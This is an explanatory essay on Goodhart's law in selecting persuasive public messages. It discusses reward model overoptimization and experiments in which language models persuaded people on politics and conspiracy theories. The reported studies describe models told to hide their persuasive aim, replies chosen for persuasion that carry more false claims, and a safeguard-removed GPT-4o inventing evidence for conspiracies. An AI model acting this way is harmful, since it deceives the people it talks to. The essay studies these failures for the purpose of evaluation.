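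In the 2018 experiments, an advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points on average on a scale of 0 to 100, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. (The article's text gives 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points and the standard deviation 0.3. Races for lower offices in 2020 fell in between, at 1.2 and 0.5. Across the three sets of experiments, the standard deviation was about half the average effect. Differences of this size matter to a campaign but are hard to detect.

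These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a real winner's score is luck. Within a single experiment, the standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.3 points in 2018 and 0.3 in the presidential race. Campaigns tested each advertisement on an average of 479 people in 2018 and 717 in the presidential race. If individual answers varied by 25 points, as in the council's example, the sampling error would be about 1.1 points in 2018 and 0.9 in the presidential race. The best of four advertisements in 2018 would then score about 4.0 points in the test and 3.2 in a fresh sample. In the presidential race, it would score 1.9 in the test and 1.0 in a fresh sample, barely better than the average advertisement.

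Testing can still be worth the money. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to produce an advertisement, $2.50 for each test participant, and $200 in advertising for each vote it gains. The simulated campaign chose advertisements by their noisy scores, but the researchers counted votes by the true effects, so luck didn't inflate the result. The best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on testing. This added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a $1 million campaign would have gained without tests, and 15,197 to the 25,000 that a $5 million campaign would have gained. The simulation assumes that effects measured in a survey all shrink by the same proportion when the advertisements run in the field, and the researchers say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this.

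These gains are less reassuring for a council that wants good reasons, because the archive's measurements combine the effects of reasons and cues. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features such as emotional tone, production quality, and facts about policy, but almost none of these predicted persuasion consistently from one set of elections to the next. The archive therefore gives no basis for dividing the true differences into reasons and cues, and the four-to-one ratio in the council's example is only an assumption.

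### Recognising and correcting the failure

The sign of regressional failure is that the top message scores lower in a fresh sample. Message 37 should fall from 7.0 points to about 4.0, and the other high scorers should on average lose the same proportion of their lead, but not all of it. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again.

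A message's measured effect can also drop on a retest for other reasons. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a retest of a COVID-19 message that appealed to reciprocity and had looked effective in earlier research. About two weeks later, in nearly identical conditions, the message had no significant effect on people's intentions to follow health guidance. The researchers suggest that the earlier result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime.

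The most direct correction is a held-out sample of residents whose answers played no part in choosing the message. The team could show message 37 to 2,000 new residents and the library notice to another 2,000. This would add 4,000 people to the original 28,000 and give a result with an error of about 0.8 points, small enough to distinguish 4 points from 7. The new control group adjusts for a general shift in opinion, but not for a change in how residents respond to the message. To rule out that change too, the team could instead split each original group at random, choose the winner with one half and score it with the other. Choosing with half the data is noisier, which lowers the expected contribution of reasons to the winner's score from 1.3 points to 1.0.

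The held-out residents need to answer the questions themselves. Some teams instead predict the answers with a statistical model, choose the option with the best prediction, and then estimate the gain with a similar model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method on simulated data about assigning refugees to cities. They built the data so that no assignment could produce more employment than a random one, but the estimated gains were still about 60 percent. Training the second model on separate data didn't solve the problem, because two models of the same type can share the same errors. They found that 53 of 55 comparable papers in *Management Science* had evaluated their decisions with a model like this. A team that picks messages with one reward model and reports the improvement predicted by a second runs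 the same risk.

A held-out sample gives an estimate of message 37's effect that is free of selection bias, but it doesn't change which message the team picked or remove the cues.

The second correction, shrinkage, needs no new residents. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with a prior estimate of the option's value. The team does this by pulling every score toward the average. In the council's example, true differences between messages account for 1.25 of the total variance of 3.5, or 36 percent, so each message keeps 36 percent of its distance from the average. Message 37's lead over the average drops from 4.7 points to 1.7, so its estimated effect is 4.0.

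Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if all the groups are the same size, but it can change the choice if they aren't, because small groups produce more extreme scores. Suppose message 52 scored 5.3 points with four times as many readers as message 37. After shrinkage it keeps 69 percent of its lead over the average, which puts it at about 4.4 points, ahead of message 37.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. A team with 100 messages can estimate the prior's variance by subtracting the known sampling variance from the variance of the scores. A campaign with four advertisements can't do this reliably and would have to take a figure from an archive. But the spread of true effects was about four times as large in 2018 as in the 2020 presidential race, so a figure from the wrong election would mislead. Shrinkage also applies to reasons and cues alike, since both are part of the true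 differences.

To change the ratio of reasons to cues, the team needs a second metric whose errors are independent of those in the first. It could have people who haven't seen the attitude results rate each message's reasons. If these ratings have an error of 1.0 point, and the team weights the two metrics to predict the reasons as accurately as possible, the top-scoring of 100 messages would be about 1.9 points above average on reasons and 0.1 on cues, a ratio of about 14 to one. Choosing by the ratings alone would give 1.8 points of reasons and no extra cues. If raters are this accurate, a council that wants good reasons gains little from measuring attitudes.

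This works only if the raters don't respond to the same cues as the residents. If a confident tone impressed both groups equally, the ratio would go back to four to one, whatever weight the team gave each metric. The team can reduce the problem by giving raters a plain list of each message's claims instead of the message itself.

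## Extremal failure under strong selection

In extremal failure, higher scores stop being associated with better reasons, so the council's top-scoring message can be a poor choice even if luck didn't affect its score. That message is usually still the best choice under regressional failure.

### How the relation breaks

Suppose the council's road safety officer can vouch for ten facts about speed limits, and each fact in a message raises its score by 0.3 points. Messages with more of these facts score higher and give better reasons. A writer who wants an eleventh fact has to use one that nobody has checked. Residents can't tell the difference, so the score still rises by 0.3 points, but the reasons stop improving and may get worse.

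Both of Manheim and Garrabrant's versions of extremal failure occur here. The relation between score and reasons changes past ten facts, and a team whose earlier messages all had between two and eight facts has no data from beyond that point. If the team compares five messages, the winner probably has fewer than ten facts, but if it compares 1,000, the winner may have twenty. A held-out sample of new residents won't reveal the problem, because the twenty-fact message would score just as well with them.

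### Rare messages with very strong cues

The relation can also break without a boundary. In the model of regressional failure, the ratio of reasons to cues stayed at four to one because the distributions were normal. Some other distributions have heavier tails, so extreme values occur more often.

Suppose a message's reasons are worth between 0 and 4 points, and its cues add an independent number of points. To score 8, a message with worthless reasons needs 8 points from its cues, while one with the best reasons needs only 4. The table shows how many times more likely the second message is to reach a given score under different distributions of cue points. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the exponential has a mean of 2. Under the power law, cues exceed *x* points with probability 1/*x*³.

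| Score to reach | Normal cues | Exponential cues | Power-law cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 700 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 million | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 12 trillion | 7.4 | 1.5 |

With normal cues, stricter selection favours good reasons more and more. With exponential cues, this advantage stops growing beyond a certain point. With power-law cues, the messages that pass a very high threshold have reasons no better than those of a message picked at random.

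In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out the general result by writing the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy and studying the top-scoring candidates as selection gets stricter. If the goal lies within a fixed range and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the average value of the goal among these candidates rises and then levels off. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless. If the discrepancy follows a power law, the average rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection. They call this a strong Goodhart's law, because further optimisation does harm.

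In the harmful case, the higher-scoring messages among those that pass tend to have worse reasons. A power-law cue that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a lot, and by more if the threshold is higher. In the example, among messages that score at least 32, those with worthless reasons average 48, while those with the best reasons average 46.

When the discrepancy between metric and goal is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of candidates, where *ρ* is the correlation between metric and goal among all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, the team should select at least roughly the top half. Safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no attitude survey could plausibly achieve.

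This rule is too strict for many cases. If good reasons have a heavier tail than cues, so that a few messages are far better argued than the rest, the metric becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring messages. Even when the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the harm can be absent until selection is very strong. In one of their examples where both follow power laws, it appeared only when selection reached about one candidate in four million.

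These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that, for normal distributions, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger if it varies more than the discrepancy, even though its correlation with the metric among the top candidates shrinks to zero. They call this case benign. The earlier example of a winner with worse reasons than average shows why the condition matters.

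Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is lowest. This might happen with a campaign's messages if writers with nothing to say use the most extreme cues. Selection then pushes the goal to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for this outcome, so a case where the goal only falls back to its average counts as weak.

Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 8 if the tail exponent is 4, and by 32 if the tail is lighter, with an exponent of 6. This is only one constructed example, but it shows that an evaluator can't judge the danger from the tail alone and also needs to know whether extreme cues accompany poor reasons.

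The theorems describe what happens as selection becomes unlimited, but the council's scale stops at 100 and its team has 100 messages. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the tails of real metrics as future work. For now, the theory explains why a proxy that works well under mild selection may fail under strong selection, but the council can't use it to predict where that would happen.

### How strongly best-of-*n* selects

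For best-of-*n*, researchers can at least calculate how strong the selection is. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen replies has moved from the distribution of ordinary replies. For a choice among *n* candidates, with natural logarithms, it is:

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This distance is about 1.6 for 12 candidates, 2.0 for 20 and 3.6 for 100. It grows slowly, and reaching 10 takes 60,000 candidates. But if a system selects again at every turn of a conversation, the distances add up. Over seven turns, they total about 11 with 12 candidates per turn and 14 with 20.

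Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the goal as this distance grows. Asking people to judge enough replies would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on preference data it generated. They then chose replies by proxy score and checked the gold scores. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

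For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed a simple curve. If *d* is the square root of the distance, the gain over an unselected reply is:

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and falls to zero at twice that value. Because the distance is the square of *d*, the gain reaches zero at four times the best distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reward models with more parameters or more training data allowed more selection before the gold score fell.

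The fall in the gold score rules out a purely regressional explanation. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score must keep rising with the proxy score if the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed. Either the error had a different distribution or another kind of failure occurred.

The models in this 2022 study were from the GPT-3 series, so its constants are of historical interest. The more important limitation for the council is that a reward model for persuasion predicts measured attitude change, which is itself a proxy for the goal of good reasons. Over-optimising the reward model in the way Gao and colleagues describe would lower actual attitude change, and the team would notice this when it tested the chosen replies on people. But actual attitude change can keep rising while the reasons get worse, and this would look like success in a test that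 measures only attitudes.

### Persuasion gains and accuracy losses in the largest experiments

Three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, run between December 2024 and May 2025 and later published in *Science*, show how this can happen. They had 76,977 participants but 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once. Except in the control groups and a few groups that read a fixed text, each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts. Some suggested telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values, and an "information" prompt asked for facts and evidence. All eight told the model not to tell participants that it was trying to persuade them.

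The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers.

The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points. The rows for the information prompt compare it with the other seven prompts.

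| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model choosing among 12 replies, open-source models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open-source models | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Ten times more training compute, open-source models | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Information prompt, older GPT-4o | +1.9 | −5.1 |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5 | +5.0 | −10 |
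| Information prompt, Grok-3 | +2.8 | −28.4 |

More computing power improved both persuasion and accuracy among models with the same chat training, so the two don't always trade off. When they do, the accuracy lost for a given gain in persuasion varies greatly. The information prompt increased GPT-4.5's persuasiveness more than Grok-3's, but reduced its accuracy only about a third as much.

Only the reward model selected replies by their predicted effect on attitudes, and it was among the methods that reduced accuracy least. Open-source models moved participants by 7.3 points before selection, so the 2.3-point gain was an increase of about a third. Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint reports that the smallest of these models, Llama3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from a base of 9.8. The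 researchers suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. The reward model also chose only among replies to the same prompt, and the researchers expect that choosing across prompts would have worked better.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Prompts that produced more checkable claims per conversation, which the researchers call information density, also tended to persuade more. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation across prompts was 0.77 (95 percent interval: 0.09 to 0.99). Across all conditions, information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion attributable to the conditions.

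The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. Among the open-source models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. This estimate is rough because the slope comes from comparisons between prompts, but the reward model was probably selecting replies mainly for other qualities. The experiments don't identify those qualities, which could have been better reasons or stronger cues.

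Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of selecting for persuasion with every method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from the language model, prompt, training method and use of personal data, then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions out of roughly 70,000. That is about one in 140, similar to the council's choice of one message in 100. Each prediction came from a model fitted to other conversations, so luck should have contributed little to the result.

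These conversations moved participants by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among participants who had initially disagreed, the accepted manuscript reports a shift of 26.1 points, which it describes as 74.3 percent more than the average of 15.2. But 74.3 percent more than 15.2 is 26.5, the figure in the preprint.

The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0 percent were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6, of which 16.0 percent were inaccurate. Multiplying these out gives approximate numbers of claims per conversation:

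| | Average | Most persuasive | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims | 4.70 | 15.75 | 11.05 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.90 | 6.75 | 5.85 |
| All claims | 5.6 | 22.5 | 16.9 |

About 35 percent of the added claims were therefore inaccurate, more than double the rate in the average conversation. Using the preprint's figures of 22.1 claims and 29.7 percent, the share is 34 percent. But the number of accurate claims also more than tripled, so selecting for persuasion gave participants much more true information as well as more false information.

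Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false claim does. If one inaccurate claim cancels out the benefit of one accurate claim, the most persuasive conversations are better, with a balance of 9.0 against 3.8 for the average conversation. The two are level if an inaccurate claim does 1.9 times as much harm as an accurate one does good, and above that ratio the average conversation is better. A council that would have to issue a public correction for every false figure would probably put the ratio above 1.9.

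### Do the models run out of reliable facts?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers worked on the experiments, offers one possible explanation for the loss of accuracy, which it says needs further research. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, models that pack more information into their replies may eventually run out of reliably accurate facts and start adding weaker material. This would be the council's example of the ten facts on a larger scale.

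The comparison between average and highly persuasive conversations is weak evidence for this, because the two groups also used different models. Comparing the same model under different prompts gives better evidence. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt, and 62 percent of them were accurate. Under the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. If it made exactly 25 and 10 claims, the information prompt would have added about 7.7 accurate claims and 7.3 inaccurate ones. Nearly half of the added claims would then be inaccurate, compared with about a fifth of the claims it made under the other prompts.

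Exhaustion would produce this pattern, but so could the prompt, which included instructions to concentrate on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and to cite specific studies. Models can easily get obscure findings and citations wrong, even in the first claim of a conversation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether accuracy falls from earlier to later claims within a conversation, or ask for many claims without asking for new ones.

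The results for Grok-3 suggest that adding claims has diminishing returns for persuasion too. The information prompt added about 8 claims per conversation for the older GPT-4o and raised persuasion by 1.9 points, or 0.23 points per claim. For Grok-3 it added about 22 claims and raised persuasion by 2.8 points, or 0.13 per claim. An evaluator who looked only at attitude change would still have preferred the information prompt for Grok-3, even though it lowered accuracy by 28 points.

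### Whether the false claims did the persuading

A loss of accuracy could cause persuasion or only accompany it. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, its persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than under the ordinary information prompt, with a 95 percent interval from 1.74 points smaller to 0.28 larger. The instruction to fabricate therefore increased persuasion very little, if at all.

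This is weaker evidence about falsehood than it might seem, because the model hardly followed the instruction. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20. An experiment that replaced a third of the accurate claims with false ones could have a different result.

The researchers also tested whether false claims were especially persuasive by comparing persuasion across all the conditions, using the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones as predictors. In every study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total. In the third study, each accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion and each inaccurate claim with about 0.01. In the second study, the figures were 0.49 and 0.14, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

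These are correlations between conditions, and a model that makes more mistakes may also persuade less well for other reasons. In the 2026 comparison with human debaters, however, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Still, neither test gives any sign that falsehood itself persuades. Inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of selecting for conversations with many claims.

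### Responding to evidence or to volume

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system was more persuasive when prompted to use information than when prompted to use storytelling or moral appeals. Theories of politically motivated reasoning had suggested that facts persuade people less than appeals to their identity or moral values. The researchers connect their result with earlier evidence that voters respond more to messages with more information, and more when they know little about a candidate. They describe the process as quasi-Bayesian, which would mean that people treat claims roughly as evidence. If so, much of the attitude change could be warranted.

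AISI instead describes "the sheer volume of fact-checkable claims" as the predictor of persuasion. A count of claims doesn't show whether they are relevant, whether several repeat the same evidence, or how strongly they support the conclusion. Participants who talked with more persuasive models agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot, but people can feel that way after hearing many weak claims.

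An experiment could distinguish the two readings by keeping the number of claims constant and varying their strength. People who respond to evidence should change their attitudes more when the likelihood ratios are higher, while people who respond to volume should change them equally in both cases. The correlation with information density can't establish whether the number of claims works as a cue, because that is a causal question.

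Even if every claim were accurate, the optimistic reading would not make all 15.9 points warranted. The models argued for positions researchers had assigned them, and could have produced an equally long list of facts for the opposite side. A list selected to support one side is weaker evidence than it looks, like the one town that a campaign picked out of forty. Still, participants who didn't know the models' purpose weren't necessarily reasoning badly.

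The experiments therefore show that selection favored making more claims even when no more reliable ones were available. This is a failure for an evaluator who wanted good reasons, but believing a false statistic that one can't check is not in itself a mistake in weighing evidence. Showing that the models exploited a bias would require evidence that participants changed their attitudes more than the claims would have justified if true.

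### Recognising and correcting the failure

To detect extremal failure, the team has to measure the quality of the reasons separately from attitude change, at several strengths of selection. It could pick the winner from random sets of 4, 16 and 64 messages, repeat this many times, and have raters who haven't seen the attitude results score the reasons in each winner. If attitude change in a fresh sample keeps rising from 4 to 64 while the reasons get worse, more attitude change no longer goes with better reasons. With regressional failure alone, the reasons would normally still improve, but more slowly than the scores used to pick the winners.

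A low correlation between attitude change and reasons among the top messages is a less reliable sign of extremal failure, because in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case the correlation can shrink toward zero while the reasons keep improving. Another warning sign is a winning message unlike any the team has studied, such as one with 22 claims when earlier messages had five or six. Raters should also check the accuracy of the claims that the winner adds to a typical message, because the average accuracy of all its claims can be high even when the added ones are less accurate.

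The most direct correction is to select less strongly. Suppose raters score the reasons in the best of 4 messages 1.2 points higher than those in an average message, but the reasons in the best of 16 only 1.0 points higher. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds, the reasons are best with five or six candidates, and the gain disappears at about 100. The formula comes from another setting, so it isn't reliable for choosing the exact number, but two measurements like these are enough to show that 16 is too many.

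The team can also keep all 100 messages and choose at random among the ten highest scorers. If scores are normally distributed, the chosen message's expected lead over the average message is about 30 percent smaller than the top scorer's. But a single message with unusually strong cues is chosen only one time in ten instead of every time. This protects against rare extremes, but it doesn't help if all ten top messages contain unreliable claims.

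To deal with unreliable claims directly, the team can apply an accuracy floor before ranking the candidates by attitude change, discarding any message in which, say, fewer than 95 percent of the claims are accurate. But a writer could then get one false claim through by adding 19 trivial true ones. Requiring writers to remove or correct every claim that fails the check prevents this. Limiting the number of claims also helps if checkers can't keep up, and it stops selection from pushing messages far beyond the range the team has studied.

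The floor may not reduce persuasion much. Without their inaccurate claims, the most persuasive conversations would still contain nearly 16 accurate ones, more than three times as many as the average conversation. The correlations in the third study suggest that the inaccurate claims added little to persuasion. The team can test this by showing residents the message with and without its inaccurate claims.

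But the accuracy score is also an imperfect metric. If a team generates thousands of candidate messages and keeps the most persuasive one that passes an automatic check, that message will tend to contain claims that the checker wrongly accepted. The team can estimate how often this happens by having people check a sample of the message's claims after selection, as long as it doesn't use the results to choose again.

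## Causal failure through cues that persuade without reasons

The council's team raised message 12's score by padding the message. Because the team changed the message itself, neither a new sample of residents nor less strict selection would correct this failure.

### From the writer's knowledge to the survey answer

A writer who knows about road safety tends to give good reasons and to write at length and with confidence. The reasons and the cues of length and confidence all affect how strong the resident thinks the case is. That impression changes her attitude, which normally determines her survey answer. The council sees only this answer, although it cares about the reasons.

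Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failure into three types according to where in such a chain someone intervenes. Shared-cause intervention changes something that affects both the goal and the metric. In their example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and scores on two different tests become less closely related. For the council, the shared cause is the writer's knowledge. Suppose that the quality of a message's reasons and its length each equal the writer's knowledge plus some independent variation, and that knowledge and each variation have a variance of 1. Quality and length then have a correlation of 0.5. If a training course makes the writers' knowledge more similar, cutting its variance to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2. This is often harmless, since every message may have improved, but length is now a much weaker sign of which writer did the research.

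Intermediary intervention changes something between the goal and the metric. Padding improves the resident's impression of the case, which lies between the reasons and her answer, without changing the reasons. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the intervention fixes the intermediary at one value, so the goal and the metric become independent. Padding rarely makes them fully independent, because residents still respond to reasons.

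Metric manipulation changes the metric without changing anything that causes it, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks. The council's team would be manipulating its metric if it dropped hostile residents from the results or worded the question so that agreeing seemed polite.

The boundary between the last two types is not sharp. In their discussion of incentives, Manheim and Garrabrant classify raising an overlooked extra cause of the metric as metric manipulation, and padding would also fit that description. It is more useful for an evaluator to separate cases by whether the resident's attitude changed, because padding can change her mind, while a leading question may change only her answer.

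All of this can happen even when the model of the chain is accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the regulator builds enough of them in one area, the windmills change the wind and the model no longer holds.

### Cues as the receiver's own proxies

Residents have much the same problem as the council. They want to know whether a message gives good reasons, but judging this takes time and knowledge, so they rely partly on features that are easier to see. The argument that follows from this is about what it means to exploit a bias, and is not an experimental finding.

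Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong messages they encounter are usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones.

Treating length as a sign that a writer is informed can be a good rule. Suppose that 60 percent of informed writers produce long messages, compared with 20 percent of uninformed writers. A resident who thinks that half of all writers are informed should then be 75 percent confident that a long message came from an informed writer.

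Suppose the uninformed writers learn that long messages score well, and 60 percent of them now write at length too. The likelihood ratio drops to one, and the resident should be only 50 percent confident. If she keeps using the old ratio, her confidence will be 25 points too high. Everyone who learned the same rule will err in the same direction. If only 40 percent of the uninformed writers wrote at length, she should be 60 percent confident, and the error would be 15 points.

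According to this argument, a sender exploits a bias by supplying a cue without the knowledge or reasons that used to come with it. Goodhart's law then applies twice. Residents agree more with longer messages, so senders write longer ones, and length stops indicating good reasons. The council measures residents' agreement, so its metric includes their error.

Causal failure therefore predicts bias exploitation more directly than regressional failure does. Selecting among existing messages can favor a cue only as far as the messages already differ in it, whereas an editor can keep adding the cue for as long as residents respond to it. But causal failure doesn't have to involve a bias, since an editor could also raise the score by inventing an accident figure.

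### Biases that were never useful and cues that still are

Some errors don't seem to come from a useful rule. A resident's estimate of local road injuries might drift toward a number she has just seen drawn in a raffle, although raffle numbers are unrelated to road injuries. A defender of the argument could reply that the numbers people mention in conversation usually bear on the topic, and that the resident is applying that rule in the wrong place. But a defender could explain almost any error this way, which makes the argument hard to refute.

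The argument is best limited to cues that informed senders produce more often than uninformed ones, such as detail and, in many settings, confidence. Other errors are still biases if receivers predictably give information the wrong weight, and adding whatever triggers them is still a causal failure, but the sender hasn't broken a proxy that used to work. The difference matters for the correction because experience with misleading senders should weaken a learned rule, but there is less reason to expect it to weaken an error that didn't come from experience.

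Relying on a cue can also be reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, treat arguments and cues as two kinds of evidence from which people draw conclusions. They reject the common view that people are persuaded either by carefully processing arguments or by responding to cues. A resident with five minutes to spare who trusts a detailed message over a two-line one is using the detail as evidence, and may be right to.

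This is a good defence of the resident, but not of the sender. In the example, 75 percent was the correct confidence until the uninformed writers changed their habits, and a resident who hasn't heard about the change can't be expected to allow for it. The sender can predict the resident's error even though the resident can't. An evaluator also shouldn't count every response to a cue as exploitation. If nobody has revised the council's 100 messages to raise their scores, length may still indicate research, which would justify some of the residents' response to it.

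The charge of bias is easiest to support when the receiver has better evidence in front of her and gives it too little weight.

### Length and the number of arguments

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested when the number of arguments works as a cue. Students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam. Some read that the exam would start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years, too late to affect them. The message contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. One weak argument was that giving the exam to graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

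According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments"), the researchers chose the arguments in a pretest and matched the strong and weak ones on other qualities, such as how hard they were to understand. The students then rated the exam on four nine-point scales, including good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

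When the exam was ten years away, the students' attitudes depended on the number of arguments but not on the quality of the arguments. When it was a year away, quality mattered and number had no overall effect. Nine strong arguments persuaded these more involved students more than three strong ones did, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones did.

Nine strong arguments also contain more reasons than three, so some of the extra agreement could be warranted. But the less involved students responded to the number of arguments whether the arguments were strong or weak, which is evidence that number worked as a cue. The pretest defined quality by readers' reactions, but Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues found that Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments for such an exam were also better by an independent standard.

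If the council tests messages on people who don't live on the affected streets, it may find that adding weak arguments helps. The same arguments could backfire with residents.

An earlier experiment had a different result. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to the communicator's likability and not to the number of arguments. The number of arguments therefore doesn't work as a cue for every inattentive reader, perhaps because some, like these students, have an easier cue to rely on.

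Wood and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test because it varied length while keeping the arguments the same. They asked 120 psychology students to list facts they believed about environmental preservation and related things they had done. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. The strong arguments cited credible sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak ones relied on support such as the opinion of a friend's father. Each argument had a long version of about 160 words and a short version about half as long. In a pretest, people had rated the two versions similarly for strength.

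The effects below are averages of the reported results for each group, on a 15-point opinion scale. A positive number means more movement toward the interviewee's position.

| Facts and experiences listed | Long instead of short | Strong instead of weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 to 6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| More than 6 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Length affected the attitudes of the students who had listed least, and argument strength affected the attitudes of those who had listed most. Both effects were statistically significant, but the evidence that the effect of length differed between the groups was weak (p < .10 at best). The researchers measured the students' knowledge rather than assigning it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

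Wood and colleagues expected the students with little to draw on to be less able to evaluate the arguments. But these students later rated the strong arguments as far more valid than the weak ones, at about 10.5 against 6.4 out of 15. Their opinions didn't follow these ratings. They could apparently recognise a weak argument but gave its weakness too little weight. This is much closer to an error of weighing than failing to check a statistic is.

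Students also thought the interviewee was somewhat more expert when his answers were long, as we would expect from the argument about proxies if people take length as a sign of knowledge.

### AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A sender who can invent evidence, choose a tone and write at any length can intervene at many points in the chain. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems persuade in this position when the conclusion is probably false. In these experiments, 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a conversation with an AI system that argued for or against the theory. A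 fact-checking system classified 91 percent of the theories in the first three studies as false, with similar percentages in each study.

The first three experiments used versions of the same model, GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. The researchers allowed both to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard model that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of false claims among those that supported the assigned side.

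| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model persuaded about equally well in both directions. An evaluator who saw only the size of the change toward the assigned position couldn't have told in which conversations the model was mostly promoting false theories. Asking participants to rate the arguments wouldn't have helped, since they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84, in the first experiment). But across all four experiments, among conversations in which the models followed their instructions, participants rated the AI slightly better when it argued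 against the theory.

Large shifts were also more common towards accuracy than away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

The truth constraint cut the average effect of arguing for a theory by nearly two-thirds. Part of the drop came from the 14.8 percent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's.

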